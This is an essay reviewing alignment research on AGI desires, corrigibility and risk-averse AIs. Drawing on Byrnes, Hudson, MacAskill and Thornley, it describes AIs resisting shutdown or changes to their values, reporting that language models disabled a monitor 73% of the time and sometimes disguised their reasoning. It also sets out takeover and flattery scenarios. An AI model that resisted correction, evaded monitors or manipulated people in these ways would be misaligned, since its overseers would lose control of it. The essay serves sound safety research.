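Drugs for diabetes and obesity may change what people want in a similar way. GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and drugs that imitate it, such as semaglutide, reduce appetite. Some people who take them also lose interest in alcohol. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) reports that in a survey of American adults, nearly half of those who drank when they started a GLP-1 drug said they had cut back within three months. The survey can't show that the drug was the cause.

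Trials of GLP-1 drugs for alcohol use disorder have given mixed results. Hedrih (2026), in *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink*, describes a randomized trial in which semaglutide missed its main target and didn't eliminate craving in laboratory tests. Participants drank about as often as before but had fewer heavy drinking days. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* reports that only 58 of 127 patients completed an earlier trial of exenatide, another GLP-1 drug. It didn't reduce drinking overall, but according to *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, it weakened the ventral striatum's response to alcohol cues. In Byrnes's scheme, the ventral striatum is part of the value function.

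If the drug made alcohol less rewarding, we would expect from the furnace example that people would drink as often but drink less each time. The learned desire to go for a drink would outlast the desire for a third glass, as the habit of booking outlasted the overnight runs. But people might also stop early because they feel full or sick. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* leaves open whether the benefit comes from a change in the brain's reward system, from weight loss or from unpleasant side effects. If drinking on the drug makes people feel sick, they may be learning from new punishments in the ordinary way. These studies measured people after weeks or months of treatment, so they can't separate an immediate change in craving from gradual relearning.

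Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively while taking drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors, and they often stop when doctors lower the dose. These drugs interfere with the pathway that carries the reward signal to the striatum, but leave the innate rules about what is good and bad unchanged. One explanation is that constant stimulation hides the dip in dopamine that normally follows a loss. Suppose a bet has a 40% chance of winning 1 and a 60% chance of losing 1. Its average reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so a gambler should learn to dislike it. If the drug makes each loss register as only −0.5, the average becomes 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the gambler learns to want the bet.

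The drugs may also strengthen existing wants without any new learning. Berridge and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, argue that addiction comes mainly from exaggerated wanting, which depends on dopamine. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* treats both salt need and amphetamine, which increases dopamine, as states that change how strongly a cue attracts an animal that has already learned its meaning.

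Rats can even come to want something that hurts them. In *Wanting what hurts*, researchers stimulated certain neurons in rats' amygdalas whenever the rats touched a rod that shocked them. The rats then climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. The shocks may still have been unpleasant, so the rats probably wanted the rod rather than the shocks. Engineers who manipulated an AGI's reward signal without changing its reward code could likewise make it want whatever happened to precede the manipulated signal.

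### Why a capable agent might resist

After its first overnight run under the new code, the furnace agent still values running the furnace at 0.8, and it now has a clue that somebody has changed its rewards. A capable agent could work out that a few more runs would end its wish to run the furnace. If it still wanted the solar cells those runs produce, it would have a reason to prevent that change.

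*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes several ways an agent could keep its desires from being changed. It could avoid situations that might change them, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes. Other researchers call this exploration hacking. It could also break into its own software and lower its learning rate, build a successor with different learning code, or give itself a way to inspect each change and undo the ones it disliked. People have little ability to alter their own learning in these ways, since brain surgery is much harder than editing a program.

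Byrnes gives the example of a man working on nuclear disarmament who is offered a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because the drug would end his work on disarmament. An AGI that cares about the distant future would have the same reason to resist an edit to its reward code. Byrnes expects any system that deserves to be called an AGI to care about the future to some extent, so he treats resistance as the normal case.

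An AGI that can manage changes in its own values, as Turner has described, would protect those values whether they are good or bad. This can help designers or hurt them. They therefore need the values to be right before the agent understands its own learning well enough to control it. The furnace example shows that they can't count on a late change to the code.

But Byrnes calls resistance "a very strong default", not a certainty. An agent can also have desires that aren't about the distant future, and some of these might lead it to accept a change or even seek one. People distrust some changes to their desires, as the word "brainwashing" shows, and young radicals sometimes ask their friends to shoot them if they turn conservative. Yet many people are glad that their desires have changed over the decades and think they have become wiser. Byrnes grants that they may partly be making the best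 of something they can't prevent.

One commenter doubted that the human example applies to a far more capable AGI, because ordinary people may not pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. This is a serious weakness, because Byrnes's example shows that an intelligent agent can welcome some changes to its desires, but not that an agent with full access to its own code would.

### Too much updating and too little

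Reward gradually shapes an agent's desires, a process Byrnes calls "sculpting." Long sculpting brings those desires closer to the reward function, including its errors, so he asks whether programmers could stop it at some point while the world-model keeps learning.

An AGI that stopped learning facts would be of little use. Byrnes thinks it is more feasible to stop its desires from changing, because much of its ability would come from foresight and planning. If it did need new desires to form useful habits, programmers could try to keep them too weak to override the important ones.

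The simplest way to keep an agent's desires from changing would be to set their learning rate to zero after a fixed time. Byrnes thinks this is too crude. He expects an agent to learn not to get caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them, so stopping early would preserve the wrong lesson. He would rather block only some updates. For example, people can learn to care about others by meeting them, without unlearning it when they are alone.

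On this account, specification gaming happens when continued updating makes the agent's desires worse, while goal misgeneralization happens when updating stops too soon or never covers the right cases. An early demonstration of goal misgeneralization used CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward code was correct, but the agent had never trained on levels where the coin was somewhere else.

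In newer experiments, versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training changed their behavior more than earlier ones after only reading about their grader's preferences. Programmers could therefore change such a model's behavior quickly by telling it about an edit to the reward code, but only because it had already learned to do whatever its grader would reward. An agent like that is also more likely to game its reward.

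### Writing a desire in directly

Programmers could avoid the lag by editing the value function instead of the reward function. In a 2023 plan that he called mediocre, Byrnes suggested waiting until an AGI had learned a concept such as human flourishing, finding that concept in its world-model, and giving it a very high value. The AGI would then want human flourishing immediately, much as someone might become fascinated by the moon after a person they idolize praises it.

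John Wentworth had proposed something similar in 2022. He expected an AI's beliefs and desires to be mixed in one learned structure, while Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to store them separately, which would make the desires easier to edit. The edit would have to come after the AGI understood the concept but before it could resist. It also depends on finding the right concept, which is the problem of grounding.

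A desire that programmers insert won't last if the AGI keeps learning from a reward function that doesn't support it. For example, if they set the value of an activity to 10 but the activity earns no reward, then with a learning rate of 0.1 its value falls to 4.8 after seven tries and below 1 after 22. Byrnes therefore proposed either turning off updates to the AGI's desires or, more realistically, changing the learning code so that the inserted desire could never fade and no other desire could grow as strong.

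An edit to the value function would work quickly but need protection from later learning. An edit to the reward function works slowly but keeps pushing the agent in the new direction. By 2025 Byrnes saw his 2023 plan as an extreme case of too little sculpting. He had also become more pessimistic about it, mainly because he thinks the concept the programmers choose won't keep the same meaning.

### Concepts that shift

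A learned concept is a loose bundle of associations, which change as the AGI thinks and learns. Suppose an AGI that wants to be helpful considers persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. This might make the fundamentalist happier, but they never asked the AGI to change their beliefs. Persuading them would fit some of the AGI's associations with helpfulness and clash with others. New technology could present it with much stranger cases.

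People in an unfamiliar situation think it over, notice how different aspects of it make them feel, and eventually reach a view. Byrnes thinks their innate social drives supply many of those feelings. An AGI with only an inserted desire would lack these drives, and he suggests it might settle on a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its old concept with new ones that have no value attached, and become indifferent to people.

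Byrnes warns that this problem looks easier than it is, because phrases like "human flourishing" and "helpfulness" partly mean "good". You use your own moral reactions to judge whether some strange future counts as human flourishing, so the concept seems easy to extend to new cases, but the AGI would use whatever associations it had learned.

Byrnes expects some readers to object that language models already give sensible answers when asked whether a science-fiction scenario is an example of human flourishing. He replies that these cases aren't really new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A genuinely new case would be as strange to an AGI as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian. His reply is fair, but it implies that a machine can learn a good deal about how people judge unusual futures, and a hybrid AGI with a language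 model inside it would start with that knowledge.

Researchers disagree about whether an AGI with shifting concepts would kill everyone, go wrong gradually, or produce a future that is good but much worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans toward the more extreme failures, though he describes this as more a feeling than an argument. One proposed remedy is to choose a concept so precise that nothing the AGI learned could blur it. Byrnes knows of no such concept that would also be safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly and useful in defending the world against other AGIs.

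In December 2025, Byrnes wrote that he still felt quite confused about how an AGI's desires would hold up as it kept learning.

### The dilemma in 2026

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes the same problem for an AGI that learns from labels marking its options as good or bad, or as honest or dishonest. If the AGI keeps learning from new labels, it will eventually reach situations, perhaps involving new technology, where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If it learns for a while and then stops, the world and its own understanding will change until what it learned no longer means the same thing.

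Byrnes adds a second dilemma, about whether to lock in values such as the belief that torture is bad. If designers lock in none, they can't predict what the AGI will want after great changes in technology and knowledge. If they lock some in, they rule out moral progress and may build an AGI that breaks when the world changes.

He describes rejecting each plan because of one problem and then its replacement because of the other, until he began to suspect no solution existed. He now thinks that was a mistake, because people would face both dilemmas even if AGI were impossible. Human moral views already change in ways nobody can predict, and people carry on without locking them in.

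If he has to choose, he mostly favors letting the AGI keep learning, as people do, and hopes it would use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. His preferred plan is an honest AGI that studies the danger and tells people what it finds. This would postpone some of the upheaval, since the AGI could start work before anyone deployed strange new technologies, but not all of it, because he thinks hard philosophical thought alone could upset an AGI's concepts.

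In the 2026 notes, he also withdraws part of his earlier explanation of kindness. In 2025 he had argued that human compassion survives partly because the brain stops revising it when nobody is present. He still believes this, but he no longer thinks that less updating generally makes an agent less ruthless. In his story of the distant aliens, he doesn't press the button because his reward function responds to his belief about whether they are happy. Pausing updates can preserve a reaction like that but can't create one. By itself, he says, pausing updates produces things like phobias, such as a fear of harmless garden spiders that survives thousands of encounters with them.

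## Whether designers could install drives humans lack, such as deference

An AGI might resist late changes to its reward code, so designers would have to choose its drives well from the start. Byrnes would copy two human drives, one to see others happy and one to have their approval. Many alignment researchers would rather give an AGI a willingness to let others switch it off or rewrite its goals, which no person seems to be born with.

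### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes calls the human drives Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes you feel good when you think a friend is happy and bad when you think they are suffering. Approval Reward comes from the same brain circuit when the other person is thinking about you. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025), Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Both rewards reverse when the other person is an enemy, and Byrnes would probably leave the enemy versions out of an AGI.

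A powerful agent whose only social drive was Sympathy Reward would be dangerous because drugging everyone, as in Byrnes's heroin-drip example, could produce more pleasure than helping them live as they choose. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes adds that such an agent might kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", a hypothetical kind of matter that feels as much pleasure as possible. He can imagine worse futures, but he wants people who like their ordinary lives to be able to keep them.

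Byrnes thinks Approval Reward stops people from behaving this way. Someone who wants their friends' good opinion learns to respect other people's preferences, follow social norms and take pride in doing so. But people also win approval by flattery, and a superintelligence could go much further. Byrnes imagines one that brainwashes people into adoring it, then alters their brains so that they can adore it more than an unaltered human could. He finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict than those of Sympathy Reward, and the effects of both together harder still.

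### An admired person in the head

Whether an approval-seeking agent would cheat depends partly on when someone judges its plans. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes imagines a man named Alex who greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could later win the real Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But Alex also imagines what Hugh would think of the plan now, and the imagined Hugh is appalled, so the plan feels bad and Alex is less likely to carry it out.

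Byrnes compares this to an agent that judges the future by its present reward function, and so sees no point in rewriting that function. Alex likewise judges his plan by Hugh's current opinion, before any deception. The admired person can even be fictional, since someone can care how they would look to a cartoon character, whom they could not brainwash.

Byrnes admits that Alex might still trick Hugh if his other motives were strong enough. A commenter asked what would correct Alex if the approval he imagined stopped matching what was good, since a fictional or long-dead judge can't object. Byrnes answered that he was describing how a human motive works, not proposing an alignment plan.

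He has also considered both sides of whether pride would survive in an agent that nobody could catch. When tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence could devise lies that it couldn't imagine being caught in. On the other hand, he feels the same discomfort when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and annoying people with an honest disagreement hardly bothers him. He concludes that what he fears is failing to be honest and correct. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's longtime leader, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power.

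One man's introspection and the example of one politician are weak evidence about a machine with more power than any politician has had. Byrnes now believes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way. In a comment on his 2025 essay, he said he hoped he hadn't implied that Approval Reward was definitely a great plan. He describes no experiment in which an artificial agent learned from either drive.

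### Remaining in control and ending up in control

Researchers call a deferential AI corrigible. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes uses the word narrowly, for an AI that lets people shut it off or change its goals. It leaves its off switch working and repairs it if it breaks, but doesn't press the switch or persuade anyone else to. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt also require that the agent not inappropriately influence the instructions it receives. They define a formal variant, shutdown instructability, and prove that it preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to users.

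A goal about how the world ends up makes deference difficult, because an agent that has been switched off can't pursue it. Byrnes therefore proposed an AI with a second kind of preference. His example is a corrigible paperclip maximizer that rates each plan by how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control", and picks a plan that does well on both.

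The word "remain" is essential because an AI that wanted only for humans to end up in control could seize power, spend 50 years covering the planet with paperclip factories, and then hand power back. That plan would violate "remain in control" from the first day. Byrnes thinks an AGI could learn a concept that covers a stretch of time, since people do this easily. The idea of going to a football game, for example, includes what happens along the way as well as how the outing ends.

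Byrnes also thinks an AI with this preference would try to keep it. The AI would reject a plan to remove the preference, or to build a successor without it, because it would judge the plan bad for human control. The AI might still lose the preference by accident. It would also make fewer paperclips than a rival that cared only about paperclips, which Byrnes regards as unavoidable.

The proposal is only a sketch. Engineers would have to attach value to the right learned concept, and Byrnes says he wouldn't bet his life that "the humans remain in control" is exactly the right one. A commenter pointed out that an AI that wants to shut down whenever you press the switch can satisfy that desire by making sure you never press it, whereas people want it to shut down if they choose to press it. Byrnes replied that the AI could rank entire histories of the world and put those in which it manipulated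 people near the bottom. This would require the AI to have a good concept of manipulation, which nobody knows how to give it.

### How deference could lose

The AI's desire for paperclips might outweigh its desire to keep people in control. Suppose it rates each plan on both and adds the ratings. Running one factory with permission gets 4 for paperclips and 3 for control, a total of 7. Seizing every factory gets 10 and −10, a total of 0. Quietly persuading people to hand over one decision after another gets 9 and −1, a total of 8, so the AI chooses that plan.

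If the designers double the weight on control, the totals become 10, −10 and 7, and the AI goes back to asking permission. But a more capable AI might find a form of quiet persuasion that gets 100 for paperclips and still only −1 for control, for a total of 98 even with the doubled weight. A balance that works for one agent can therefore fail for a more capable one, unless the designers limit how much paperclips can add to the total.

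Byrnes has the same worry about combining sympathy with pride. An AGI that wanted both maximum pleasure and respect for social norms might gradually change the norms until they permitted hedonium. He answers that the part of the AGI that cares about norms can also plan ahead, so it would notice the gradual change and object. Human norms drift because nobody is in charge of them, whereas a single superintelligence could foresee where its actions were leading. He no longer thinks this worry shows that the plan can't work, but he still thinks it might go wrong in practice. His answer assumes that the pride is strong enough to affect the decision, and he doesn't know how strong that is.

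Alignment researcher Max Harms would train an AI to defer to human control as its sole objective, with no moral values or rules against harm, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. Developers would reward the AI for things like being willing to shut down or give up power. No other goal would then compete with deference, but the reward has the same weakness as a penalty for detected lies, because an agent could earn it by appearing willing to shut down whenever anyone was checking. An AI with no other values would also do harm if the people in charge asked for it.

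Another suggestion is to make the AI want whatever its overseers want but leave it unsure what that is, so that it defers to them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a 2017 result of this kind, the off-switch game. Suppose an AI thinks a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its overseer and a 30% chance of being worth −30. Going ahead without asking is worth 7 − 9 = −2 on average. If the overseer knows the plan's true value and can stop it, letting the overseer decide is worth 7 on average, so the AI leaves the off switch alone.

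The reason to defer disappears once the AI has learned all it can about the overseer's wishes. If it is certain that the plan is worth 10, asking can't improve the result, and it loses 10 if the overseer stops the plan by mistake. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Byrnes gives an extreme version in which the AI resists shutdown and kills its overseer. It then takes apart the overseer's brain to learn exactly which future that person preferred, and creates that future. The danger is greatest when the AI is certain but wrong, because that is when people most need to stop it.

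### Why Byrnes prefers a drive to find the truth

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes judges corrigibility "strictly worse and harder" than his plan for an honest AGI that studies the dangers of superintelligence. He uses the term more broadly here than he did in 2021, to mean that an AGI wants to be a helpful assistant with whatever people are already doing, an idea he associates with Paul Christiano.

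His first main reason is that an AGI that wants people's immediate approval will flatter them, and one that wants their eventual approval will brainwash them. An AGI that takes pride in being helpful will still flatter people, because few of them think it helpful to keep pressing a point after someone has asked to drop it. His second is that such an assistant would probably spend its time on ordinary requests, when someone urgently needs to protect the world from other AGIs.

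Byrnes hopes that an AGI could come to take pride in truth-seeking the way some people come to take pride in a hobby. He imagines a man called Bob who becomes a proud wine connoisseur, either because people he admires love wine or because he loves drinking it. In the second case, Bob finds other enthusiasts exciting, comes to admire them, and then feels proud of being the sort of person they would admire. Similarly, an AGI with an innate dislike of confusion might come to admire people who work things out and explain them, and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes suspects that some crosstalk between one's own enjoyment and thoughts about other people also contributes, but he is unsure how it works.

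The finished AGI could read any book or website but not change anything, think perhaps 100 times faster than a person, and discuss its ideas with people. Byrnes thinks the public would accept this more readily than most plans. He also warns that the AGI might be wrong or get stuck, that people might ignore its good advice, and that it might have to do dangerous research itself to understand the threat. A record of accurate forecasts or great powers of persuasion might help people believe the AGI, though he calls such persuasiveness "a double-edged sword".

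Byrnes's comparison is less one-sided than "strictly worse" suggests. In the dialogue before it, an imaginary optimist objects that a truth-seeking AGI could probably convince people of anything, so a mistake in its motives would be disastrous. An imaginary pessimist replies only that a mistake in a corrigible AGI would be disastrous too. The optimist also says that a flatterer can do useful work if people can check the results. Byrnes doubts that any checkable task would protect the world, but his doubt depends on the assumption that other groups are close behind.

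The truth-seeking plan also needs some deference. Byrnes says that if the AGI cares too much about the future, it will escape and act on its own, and if it cares too little, it won't concentrate on what matters. He hopes for a happy medium because some people seem to have found one. But a person who knows the right answer and can't persuade anyone usually lacks the power to impose it, whereas a truth-seeking AGI might have that power. It would therefore need to want people to make the decision, and Byrnes hasn't explained how to make it want that. He also describes no test of a truth-seeking drive in an agent.

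### Paying an agent to accept correction

Designers could also try a drive that has no human counterpart. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that an AI's motives might be alien and still safe enough. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes no person would, yet work well enough for real use. But he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to stop smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power.

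Hudson's design starts with almost any goal and changes the reward so that the agent accepts correction. Suppose an agent earns 10 for reaching a target. The direct path crosses a tile that sends a shutdown request nine times out of ten. Pressing a button disables the tile but requires a detour that reduces the value of reaching the target to 8.

If the agent can refuse requests, it goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down, which is worth 10. If the designers forbid refusal, going straight is worth only 1, so the agent takes the detour and presses the button that blocks shutdown requests. If they give it a large reward for shutting down, it may go looking for shutdown requests. They could penalize pressing the button, but a capable agent might find ways of blocking requests they hadn't thought of.

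Hudson lets the agent refuse for free, and then rewards it as though it had refused even when it accepts:

R = Q + δ (if the agent accepts requests)

R = Q (if it refuses them)

Q is the long-run reward that the agent's critic predicts for an action, assuming the agent refuses every request. The bonus δ can be small. If δ is 1, going straight and accepting earns 11, going straight and refusing earns 10, and the detour earns 9 or 8. The agent therefore heads for the target and shuts down if asked. Its discount factor is 0, so losing later rewards to a shutdown doesn't affect its choices. It also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so tampering with the reward during the action comes too late to help.

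MONA, the DeepMind method that looks only one step ahead, relies on an overseer's opinion of each step. Hudson's agent uses its own predictions instead, so it could follow good plans that people don't understand. Hudson proves that the change doesn't reduce performance as long as nobody sends a request.

### What Hudson's agents did

Hudson tested the design on small neural networks in a grid like this one, training each version 64 times. In the two layouts where the designated tile could send requests, it did so 90% of the time, and the agents accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of tests, or nearly every time they were asked. Agents with ordinary training, or with an extra reward for accepting, shut down in less than 10% of tests. When Hudson made refusal impossible, the agents pressed the button that disabled the requests in up to 80% of tests.

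In another grid, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered a request to change their goal. A large reward for accepting the request worked nearly as well as Hudson's method there, but those agents often ignored ripe fruit next to them to go and trigger a change.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it saw that they meant to cheat. When the models knew how to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When their instructions described the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost none. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, so an agent can accept correction and still need a lot of it. Because Hudson changed only the instructions, the result shows that the models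 can follow such a goal when told to, but not that training would instill one.

This design has the advantage that code can check for deference. Reward code cannot directly recognize honesty or happiness, but it can record whether the agent chose to accept a request. Engineers would still have to decide which channels count as legitimate and make sure the agent always loses reward for blocking them, because if it could block requests without a penalty, it would earn the same reward as if it left them alone. They would also have to trust whoever sends the requests, since that person could redirect the AI for private ends.

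The proof assumes an agent that pursues the reward Hudson gives it and cares only about the next one. If a brain-like AGI came to want the target for its own sake, it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown. Hudson thinks the training should help even if the agent doesn't pursue reward, because accepting always earns more reward than refusing and the agent never gains by giving up reward to block requests. Hudson also thinks it is reasonable to treat short-sightedness as the default, with long-term goals appearing only if something in training produces them. If Byrnes is right that any AGI will care about the future to some extent, we can learn little from the small grids, since an agent that only has to cross a few squares has little chance to develop plans of its own.

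### Preferring a small payment to the universe

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, takes a different approach. It assumes that developers may fail to give an AI the right goals, and tries to make rebellion unattractive anyway. The AI could want paperclips or anything else, as long as it would choose a likely small payment over a less likely chance of taking over the world. Their recommended measure of how much the AI values its wealth is

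u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, e is about 2.718, and α (alpha) sets how strongly the AI dislikes risk. The value u never exceeds 1, however large w becomes. With α at 0.01, a certain $40 has a value of about 0.33 and a 50% chance of $100 has a value of about 0.32, so the AI takes the $40.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and will leave it with nothing if it fails. If the AI values the universe at 1, rebelling is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Now suppose people offer it $394 to cooperate, which it values at 0.981, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. Cooperating is then worth 0.51 × 0.981, or just over 0.5, so the AI cooperates. Paid as a wage, the $394 comes to about 10 cents a day. At the same odds, an AI that valued each extra dollar equally would demand about 98% of the universe to cooperate.

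No payment is enough if the AI thinks it is more likely to win a rebellion than to get paid. If its chance of winning were 60% and its trust in the payment 51%, even an unlimited offer would be worth only 0.51 to it, compared with 0.6 for rebelling. MacAskill and Thornley accept that an extremely powerful AI, nearly certain of success, would rebel. They want somewhat weaker risk-averse AIs to do safety research first, and want to pay those AIs to reveal any bad goals they have.

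Too much caution would also cause trouble. With α at 0.01, the AI prefers a 51% chance of earning $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10. With α at 1, it would steal the $10, because it cares far more about getting some money than about how much it gets. But the range of workable settings is wide. An AI with an α of 0.000001 would cooperate for about $3.9 million, which might be a low price for a superintelligence's labor.

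### Training on small gambles

MacAskill and Thornley would train the AI by offering it real choices between sure sums and gambles. They would run the gambles it chose and let it spend its winnings, subject to safety checks. Rewarding the right choice is easy, because developers can calculate which option has the higher value. But they couldn't safely offer the AI a real chance to take over the world, so it would have to apply what it learned from small stakes to stakes that large.

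Initial experiments on language models are encouraging but limited. MacAskill and Thornley report that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. The high-stakes gambles were hypothetical, so the results concern what models choose when they read about such gambles. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a reply on behalf of MacAskill and Thornley says they are unsure whether training could make a superintelligence reliably risk-averse, but think the chance is worth pursuing. In another discussion, a commenter worried that the training might make a scheming AI cautious about everything, including admitting its goals in return for payment.

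### Byrnes's reply

A reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggested risk aversion as a better plan than any of Byrnes's. Byrnes, who hadn't read all of MacAskill and Thornley's report, replied with a case in which an AI receives $500 if people like its advice on how to stop a rogue superintelligence. Bad advice that sounds good would be sure to earn the money, even though the rogue AI would later destroy everyone. Good advice might sound unpleasant, and people might reject it.

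If the AI cares only about its money and α is 0.01, $500 is worth about 0.993 to it. Pleasing advice is therefore worth 0.993, and a rebellion with a 50% chance of success is worth 0.5. Honest advice that people have a 60% chance of accepting is worth 0.596, so the AI chooses the pleasing advice. The same preference for a small, likely payment that stops it from rebelling also leads it to flatter people. If people have less than about a 50% chance of accepting the honest advice, that advice is worth less than rebellion too.

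MacAskill and Thornley suggest delaying payment until people can judge the work, auditing samples of it, or having another AI criticize it. These methods could work for much ordinary research. Byrnes answers that a delay doesn't help if the first sign of bad advice is that a rogue AI has already taken over.

People could avoid this problem by not checking the AI's plans before it acts, but Byrnes thinks the AI would then have no need to gamble. It could run a hundred copies of itself on servers around the world, each with its own income, and people's offers would lose their special importance. The reader replied that an AI with this utility function makes the same choices between gambles however rich it is. That is true, but it doesn't help if the AI can take what it wants with almost no risk. The reader accepted that Byrnes had found a flaw, but still thought people could hand over control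 safely.

Risk aversion could also be dangerous in an AI motivated by sympathy. MacAskill and Thornley argue that an AI that cares only about human welfare, and is risk-averse about it, might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly because it slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out that future. They advise companies not to combine the utility function they propose with a goal of maximizing welfare, unless respect for rules, laws and instructions limits what the AI will do. An AGI whose strongest drive was Sympathy Reward would have a goal much like the one they warn against.
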